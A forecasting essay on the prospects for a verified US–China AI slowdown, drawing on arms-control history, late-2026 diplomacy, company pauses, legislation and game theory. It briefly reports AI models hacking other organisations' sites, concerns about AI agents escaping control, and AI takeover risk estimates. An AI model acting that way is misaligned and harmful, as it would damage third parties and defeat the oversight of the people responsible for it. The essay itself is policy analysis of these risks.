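The Baruch Plan is the case AI researchers discuss most, because a country with a monopoly on a decisive technology offered to give it up. On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment. Under the plan, other countries would accept intrusive inspections at once, and the United States would give up its bombs later. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan.

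*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that talks on the Baruch Plan had failed by the end of 1946, and that the American government had lost whatever hope it had by the middle of that year. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, dates the end to the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, because negotiations continued until then. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against treating a single episode as a statistic. They think it is more informative that the plan became official American policy at all, when it would have seemed naive a few years earlier, and that much of its support was shallow or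 cynical.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, while the other members gave up the option in exchange for help with nuclear energy. Inspectors can check reactors and fuel plants without learning much about a country's other forces. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The treaty has lasted more than fifty years, although North Korea left it and three other nuclear-armed states never joined. It is a good precedent for the United States and China keeping dangerous AI from other countries, but a poor one for the two of them limiting their own development.

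Countries renounced a whole class of weapon under the Biological Weapons Convention, but many generals thought the weapons were of little use, and the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for almost twenty years. A forecaster who judged the convention only by its years in force would count it as one of the great successes, so a treaty's lifespan can overstate how long it worked. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank that distrusts arms control, says Washington tends to keep honouring agreements, and to avoid calling out violations, long after opponents have stopped complying (NIPP, 2026).

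The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It worked because a handful of companies made most of them, substitutes were in development, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. START and New START worked because they capped the numbers of weapons that both sides already understood, and each side kept enough to destroy the other, so modest cheating would have gained little. In 2021, when New START was about to expire, the Biden administration extended it for five years without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes. The war in Ukraine then ended cooperation. The Iran deal failed because a new American president disliked it, even though inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying. Since then, every country negotiating with the United States has had to consider whether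 a deal will survive the next election.

The UN discussions on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, are the only case here that concerns AI. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks by The Science Diplomat's count, governments agreed to start drafting rules. They have until 2028 and have not promised that the result will be binding. The talks take place under a convention with 128 member countries that decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A deal between two countries would avoid that problem, but it would still face activists' other complaint, that Russia and the United States want more freedom to build such weapons.

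An agreement can slow AI development only if it takes effect in time. The Montreal Protocol, New START and the Iran deal each took about two years from the start of talks to entry into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took five, the Biological Weapons Convention six and START twelve. The three quickest all built on an earlier agreement, and AI has nothing comparable. AI talks that moved at the pace of the slower three would finish well after Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff, even if they began tomorrow.

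A near-disaster can speed up cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war, gave the first impetus to real arms control between them, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a history from the American Foreign Service Association. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than a year later. The years after a near-disaster are probably a better reference class than all years together for estimating the chance of cooperation after a serious AI accident.

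### A narrower class

Six of the eight attempts led to an agreement in force, and four of those gave the parties some way to check each other's compliance and lasted a decade or more. This doesn't mean that half of all attempts succeed, because people remember signed treaties and forget talks that went nowhere, and the table includes agreements that required little of the strongest countries.

A narrower class contains only attempts by leading powers to restrain an important technology while it was still new. The Baruch Plan, the Biological Weapons Convention and the autonomous-weapons talks qualify, and none of them has yet produced a restraint that the parties could check. Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%, for the next attempt. But the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences arguably belongs too. The parties could check it by satellite, and it held for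 thirty years. Including it raises the figure to 33%. Adding the superpowers' three failed attempts between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons lowers it to 22%, and each of these lists is defensible.

These rates are per serious attempt, and serious talks on slowing AI may never begin. If there were a 50% chance that they began in time, the overall chance of a checkable deal would be between 10% and about 17%. That is within the 5 to 20% range that 80,000 Hours reports, but the match is only somewhat reassuring, because the 50% is an assumption and the rates come from half a dozen cases.

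### Whether AI is harder or easier to restrain

The clearest reason to adjust the historical rate down is that more money is at stake in AI. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the market for CFCs at the time of the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion, with the chip company Nvidia's 2025 value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a whole company. Scher, who works on MIRI's draft treaty, guesses that the real difference is about thirtyfold. Most of the money in AI also belongs to private companies, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons that past treaties limited. AI also has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, which made it easier to agree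 on a cap.

Nearly every technology that treaties have limited is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. How hard a technology is to limit depends on how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and how much of the economy relies on it. Both factors make it hard to limit drones, motor vehicles, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and satellites since the 1970s. Of these five, only biotechnology is under a major arms control agreement, which the Soviet Union broke. AI has the same two problems, and it also changes faster than negotiators work, so a limit drafted around this year's training methods may not cover next year's.

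Governments may also be unwilling to pay for strict checks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that states would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, but added that this could change as the risks became more pressing. By 1946 people had seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city, whereas no AI accident has yet been comparable.

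On the other hand, Scher estimates that about three plants produce the main component of nearly all advanced AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* names the important companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, which design chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel and China's SMIC, which manufacture them. Washington or Beijing could influence all of them. CFC production was similarly concentrated. Some of the politics is also easier than in 1946. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and that their interests conflicted less completely.

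The most important difference may be that superintelligence could destroy the country that builds it. A nuclear arsenal strengthens its owner, but a misaligned AI would be as dangerous to a cheater as to everyone else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that danger reduces G, the gain from cheating. In the example above, with λ at 20%, cutting G from 30 to 10 would let the deal hold without monitoring. But the gain falls only if leaders believe in the danger, because a president who thinks superintelligence will be obedient still sees a gain of 30. Forecasters who expect leaders to become convinced in time therefore have good reason to start above the historical rate, and those who expect leaders to keep seeing AI mainly as a source of wealth and military power should start below it.

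## Measuring how far current conditions are from a deal

A historical success rate per attempt is useful only if governments try to reach a deal, so a forecaster also has to judge how close the United States and China are to trying. The table below lists what a verified slowdown would need and how much of it exists.

| What a verified slowdown needs | What exists in early December 2026 | In place? |
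|---|---|---|
| Leaders who want it | Trump opposes controls; Xi wants AI kept under human control, but his government rejects the calls to slow down | No |
| A negotiating channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel, both agreed in September | Partly |
| Legal power to slow companies | American state laws on disclosure, and federal bills that have not passed | Not in the United States |
| Company consent | OpenAI and Anthropic favour a coordinated slowdown | Partly |
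| Public support | 64% of American adults say AI is developing too fast | Probably in the United States, unclear in China |
| An agreed measure of progress | OpenAI has proposed one, and Anthropic disputes it | No |

The top row matters most, because no amount of public support or company goodwill can produce a deal if the president refuses. A president who wanted a deal could open talks within weeks and ask Congress for the necessary law.

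### From an employees' letter to the Washington summit

The push for a slowdown in the second half of 2026 came largely from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message. The employees asked only for the means to slow down later, which probably made it easier for their employers to agree.

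In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic went further. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade had spread widely online. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune on 11 September that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a letter asking the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. He said they should at least promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. He also repeated that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, which made Beijing's support for the letter hard to win.

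Both governments responded on 14 September. Trump wrote on his social network that the only guardrail the country needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance of AI. Unlike Trump, Guo was rejecting the alarm rather than controls themselves, so China could keep talking about safety without offering to slow down.

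Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that any agreement was "a long way" off. He thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models, but the two governments had not yet agreed on what role government should play or which models to test and how. A slowdown would require them to settle these questions and then agree on a limit.

Officials did make some progress that month. The Hong Kong business newspaper 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal AI dialogue, with an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent hoped the two sides could reach a common view of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that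 the two countries held their first AI dialogue within that round of trade talks. Outside the trade talks, American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, though those talks never had a second round. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reports that Xi used the visit to call for safeguards while Trump resisted them.

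The results came out two days later. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, listed a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, whose next round is in November. The two governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Neither government announced a limit on what AI anyone may build or how fast.

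The two sides use different names for the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still calls the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a headline about the two countries cooperating on "super intelligence" does not mean they have discussed delaying superintelligence in the stricter sense.

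### What Shenzhen added

The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said a week earlier that the American side would focus on AI there. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the website of a Hong Kong broadcaster, reports that he hoped for a channel to warn of risks and an exchange of standards for testing large models.

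The channel was the Washington summit's most concrete result, but two months later it was still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what a government should do after receiving a warning. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

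Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. This move is closer to the AI Futures Project's Plan B, in which the United States holds China back, than to Plan A. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed at the summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. Xi again asked for coordination to keep the technology under human control. According to the Chinese account of their conversation, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

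The American side made two further claims. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the most specific result of the meeting, and it goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI, not how fast companies improve it, and outsiders would have almost no way to check it.

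APEC as a whole promised less. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired its senior officials' meetings, spoke of an "important consensus" on AI, but AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) describes the members' focus as safe deployment and responsible use. An economy can do both without its companies slowing their race to build the next model.

There is no public sign that the November dialogue took place as a separate session. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as due that month. The officials may be counting their conversations in Shenzhen as the November round. Abiri considers the incident channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system.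 Such requirements might slow companies down as a side effect, though nobody could predict by how much.

The leaders' next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, calls the improvement in relations fragile. The trade truce behind it runs only until 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks and relies on some of the same officials. If the truce collapsed, the dialogue would probably stop too, much as the Geneva talks did.

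### What the companies have given up

A company can ask governments for a slowdown without changing what it does, so its own conduct is better evidence that it would consent to one. Anthropic's conduct is the clearest example. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, although a company can still use a model it hasn't released.

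In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors don't stop at all. Plan A aims for ten years, more than a thousand times as long as the modelled postponement. If every leading developer had stopped for the same six weeks, the postponement might have been closer to 42 days, roughly seventeen times what Anthropic achieves alone.

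Another of Amodei's measures may matter more as a precedent. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This only slightly slows the process that would drive the takeoff, but a government could lengthen the wait and require it of every company.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This resembles the rising ceiling on capability in Plan A, except that companies would set it instead of governments. A ceiling also needs a scale, and OpenAI's chief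 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words and pieces of words in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th one before seeing it. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and at one in five its perplexity would be 5. Lower is better, so a limit would presumably be a minimum, and companies would not train a model that scored below it until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

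The measure is attractive because it yields a single number and tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A company that had reached the perplexity floor could still make its model much better at writing software or doing research without improving its text prediction. This objection is serious because a slowdown that relied on perplexity might slow only one of the two main ways of improving a model. Still, any deal that limits capability will need a numerical measure, and the companies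 have started to debate one.

Agreement among companies also creates a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown looks a lot like such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had already made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

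信報 reported in September that Bessent considers the companies responsible for what they build and thinks they can slow down whenever they like. That is true of each company separately, but to slow down together they would need either some protection from lawsuits or a law ordering them to do so. Under such a law, they would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement with each other.

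### Law, Congress and public opinion

China's government can already order its companies to slow down, so it is mainly the United States that lacks the legal power to do this. Existing US laws mostly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that from January 2027 the largest developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. California has required published frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. Such laws would give officials more information about what the companies are doing, but no power to control how fast they develop AI.

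The boldest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), which is hostile to the bill, says it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. These measures are closer to MIRI's halt than to Plan A. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban is close to Plan A's rule against runaway automation of AI research.

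The companies' own legislative ideas are weaker. Under a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, which deals with overriding state laws. Because the blocking power would apply only when catastrophe is imminent, it could stop a particular model but not slow a whole industry for years.

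The November elections made some kind of AI law more likely. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and take control in January 2027, and WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says strong AI legislation has become much more likely. It adds that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, although AI seems to have decided few votes outside local contests. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The new Congress can therefore give the president the power to slow companies down if he wants it, but will find it very hard to pass such a law over his veto.

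Public opinion has moved further towards a slowdown than the law has. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result measures support for a deal with China. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, or care much more about electricity bills. The polls show that a president who wanted a slowdown could find voters who support it, but not that voters would punish a president who didn't want one.

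There is less evidence about Chinese opinion. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A regional average is weak evidence about China in particular, and Chinese leaders don't have to win elections. But if the Chinese public shares the general mood in Asia, Xi is under less pressure at home to slow AI development than an American president may soon be.

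Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi's phrase about human control is nearly identical to Burnham's. But the compact does not limit the speed of AI development, and Trump has just promised to oppose global regulation. The compact's independent checks could still be useful, since a slowdown would need similar checks between the United States and China.

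### Weighing small steps against a fast start

All of this can be seen as trivial compared with the goal. The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents, but they haven't said what counts as an accident. The only leading developer to have delayed a training run did so by two or three days. Trump has said repeatedly that he doesn't want controls, and his administration tightened the chip restrictions in the same week that he praised his friendship with Xi. Nobody in either government has publicly proposed discussing a limit on AI development, let alone inspections.

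The other way to judge current conditions is to compare them with December 2025, when almost none of this existed. The Geneva talks had lapsed, and the heads of the leading American companies were not asking their government to negotiate a slowdown with China. Within five months of the employees' letter, two of those companies had endorsed a coordinated slowdown, the two presidents had created a channel for AI incidents and discussed AI at two summits, and a British prime minister had made human control of AI a goal for the G20. Trump's language also shifted slightly, from describing a president as the only guardrail in September to speaking of "minimum guardrails" in November.

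Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different forecasts. The remaining distance is the better guide to the next year or so, while the speed of change matters more for 2029 and later. Speed is easy to overrate because governments take the easiest steps first. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. So far Washington and Beijing have taken only steps like the hotline, and neither has given up anything it wanted. A concession, such as a visit by Chinese experts to an American data centre or a delay that both governments required, would be a more informative sign.

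Choussat and Khoja think only political will is missing, because human inspectors with wide access to the companies could verify a slowdown without new technology. They also expect that political will could appear quickly if AI caused mass unemployment or put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach. If they are right, a checklist like the one above understates the chance of a deal after a shock, since several of its rows could change within weeks. The preparations made in 2026 would then be more useful than they seem now, because a government in a crisis tends to use whatever channels and draft laws it already has. But both work for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on these risks. Leaders could also respond to a shock by speeding up AI development.

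There may be little time left to negotiate a deal. The quickest of the earlier agreements took about two years from the start of talks to entry into force. At that pace, negotiations on actual limits would have to begin this month for a deal to take effect by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff. For a deal by the end of 2029, they would have to begin by the end of 2027, when Trump will still have more than a year in office. The earlier estimate from past attempts assumed a 50% chance that serious talks would start in time, which gave an overall chance of between 10% and about 17%. That 50% looks too high for talks that have to begin by the end of 2027. Cutting it to 30%, a judgement call, lowers the overall chance to between 6% and 10%. A forecaster who expects the takeoff in the 2030s has less reason to make that cut, because a new president could open negotiations in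 2029 and still have time to finish them.

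## Judging whether the United States and China would agree

Serious talks will begin only if both governments come to prefer a slowdown to a race, and a deal will follow only if each expects the other to keep to it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these two conditions. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes the superpowers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both held back. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, thinks this description may make the situation look harder than it is.

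### How believed risk changes the game

Carlsmith imagines a government that sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. To compare its options, the government also has to put a value on the futures in which people survive. Suppose, for illustration, that it values a world order it leads at 100, a shared order at 70, an order its rival leads at 40, and extinction at 0. Assume also that if both sides race, each is equally likely to finish first.

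The right-hand column below uses Carlsmith's risks, and the middle column divides each by five. Racing alone at high risk, for example, is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63.

| What happens | Value if racing first carries a 10% risk | Value if racing first carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 69 | 63 |
| This government races alone | 90 | 50 |
| The rival races alone | 35 | 16 |
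| Both race | 63 | 33 |

At low risk, racing is better for each government whatever its rival does. It is worth 90 instead of 69 if the rival is restrained, and 63 instead of 35 if the rival races. Both governments would still prefer mutual restraint (69) to a mutual race (63), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At high risk, restraint is better if the rival is also restrained (63 against 50), but racing is still better if the rival races (33 against 16). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a hare if he doubts the others.

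With these values, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when a government puts the risk of racing first at about 35%. If it valued a shared order at 90 instead of 70, 12% would be enough. The game depends on the risk leaders perceive, whatever the true risk is. Lifland puts the chance of an AI takeover after an American race at 75%, so for him the game is a stag hunt. An official who puts it at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one who sees no risk may not want a deal even if the other side were certain to comply.

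Carlsmith likewise argues that leaders with false beliefs could leave the world worse off than either game suggests. He also describes a more hopeful case. If each additional racer adds a separate chance of disaster, holding back can be the better choice even when a rival is racing.

Even in the stag hunt in the high-risk column, a government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 57%. Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. She thinks the two governments can have this confidence without trusting each other, if cheating can be detected and would hurt the cheater.

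### The commitment problem

The table shows a slowdown as a single choice, but a real one would last for years while the balance of power shifted. A state that is gaining power can sincerely promise restraint today but cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to race, or even fight, while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can prevent a deal that both sides want.

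Plan A's open research would end the United States' lead in algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would be a serious concession to China. It would also be permanent, because Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned if China later left the deal. Carlsmith expects national security officials in the leading country to find this very hard to accept. In return, Plan A guarantees the United States some of its present advantage in compute. This would worry China, because the United States would probably use its extra chips to pull ahead if the deal collapsed.

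Suppose American officials expect an 80% chance of winning if they race now, but only a 50% chance if they sign a deal and it collapses. If they see a 50% risk in racing, a race now is worth about 43 to them, a deal that lasts is worth 63 and one that collapses is worth 33. Signing then makes sense if they think the deal has at least a 34% chance of lasting. If they see only a 30% risk, they need a 74% chance. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the people who proposed Plan A see roughly a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If every impairment counted as a collapse, the deal would have about a 52% chance of lasting, so officials who see a 50% risk in racing would sign and those who see a 30% risk would refuse.

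The incentives to cooperate may improve once a deal is in force. Kokotajlo argues that each year of growth under the deal gives both countries more to lose if it breaks down, especially if they would then destroy each other's new data centres. That helps a deal survive, but it does less to persuade a president to sign one that requires giving up the lead in the first year.

### Beijing's reasons

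China has the simpler strategic case for a deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie benefits the likely loser most. In the game, a country with a one-in-five chance of winning does better with a shared order even if AI carries no risk. Its expected payoff is 52 from racing (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40) and 70 from a shared order.

Kokotajlo guesses that Chinese leaders believe time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as they hold both beliefs. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face could make them take loss of control more seriously. They could also stop believing that time is on their side if they concluded that America's advantage in compute would keep it ahead for the few years that matter. Even six months in which only the United States had superintelligence would then look intolerable to them.

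Chinese experts seem to take the dangers of AI more seriously than they used to. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes an expert who argues that no winner can escape the risks of AI. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, so this argument is at least acceptable to the Chinese government.

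China might also lose less from a limit on the most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications, because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing, and that it has built its AI strategy around this. A limit on new capabilities would suit that strategy if companies could still use existing ones in factories.

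The case against a deal is mostly suspicion of American motives. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one both aim to contain China. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) argues that the executives want to keep their market dominance, noting that their companies are adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's September letter also opposed chip sales to China.

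Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in the Economist article *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the 19th century have made Chinese officials wary of any deal that might slow the country's development or keep it in second place. Plan A's guarantee of an American compute advantage could easily look like such a deal. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

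Gao's remark is stronger evidence than the newspaper articles because he advises the government. But a country that expected to bargain would also start by rejecting the other side's idea, so none of this shows how Beijing would respond to a concrete offer. The best test would be an offer in which the United States visibly gave something up, because that would contradict the Chinese reading of American motives. Kokotajlo thinks the chip controls have probably made cooperation less likely, more because of smuggling than resentment, since smuggling may leave Beijing unable to account for its own chips.

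### Washington's reasons

Kokotajlo has no firm view on which government is less likely to want a deal, but he would pick the United States if he had to choose. He expects Americans to take loss of control more seriously than the Chinese do, but also to feel that being in the lead makes it acceptable to keep going. With the values above, a US government that saw an 80% chance of winning the race would want a deal, even a perfectly enforced one, only if it put the risk of racing at 24% or more.

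He has other arguments for officials who doubt that AI could escape control. If superintelligence is as powerful as its makers expect, a president and a company's chief executive might fight over who commands it, and the winner could become a dictator. Someone who wants the United States to beat China because the United States is a democracy should therefore worry about whether it would stay one. Other countries might also go to war to avoid being left helpless. No president could use nuclear weapons to win a struggle at home. So if leaders accept this reasoning, the leading country gains more from restraint than the nuclear precedents suggest.

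But the same belief also makes winning more attractive. A deal needs the president's consent more than anyone else's, and Kokotajlo concedes that presidents and the heads of AI companies are the hardest people to persuade, because they might hope to control the superintelligence themselves.

Money and party politics also favour the race. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, which gives companies and their investors a huge incentive to resist delay. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says that many people in the American AI industry and government strongly oppose cooperation with China, and that the Trump administration won technology leaders' support by promising them free rein. Those leaders have called for a slowdown since September, which weakens this point,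 but their companies still compete. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in July after their models hacked other organisations' sites, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April that it would be "game over" if America didn't win in AI, according to *MAD problem*. Taken literally, this supports a well-enforced deal. If losing is as bad as extinction (scored 0 instead of 40), the 24% threshold falls to 15%, because a country that might lose has more to gain from a guaranteed tie. But the confidence it needs in its rival rises from 57% to 66% if the two are evenly matched and the risk is 50%. Officials this afraid of losing should therefore want strict verification, but they mostly argue for going faster, presumably because they expect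 to win.

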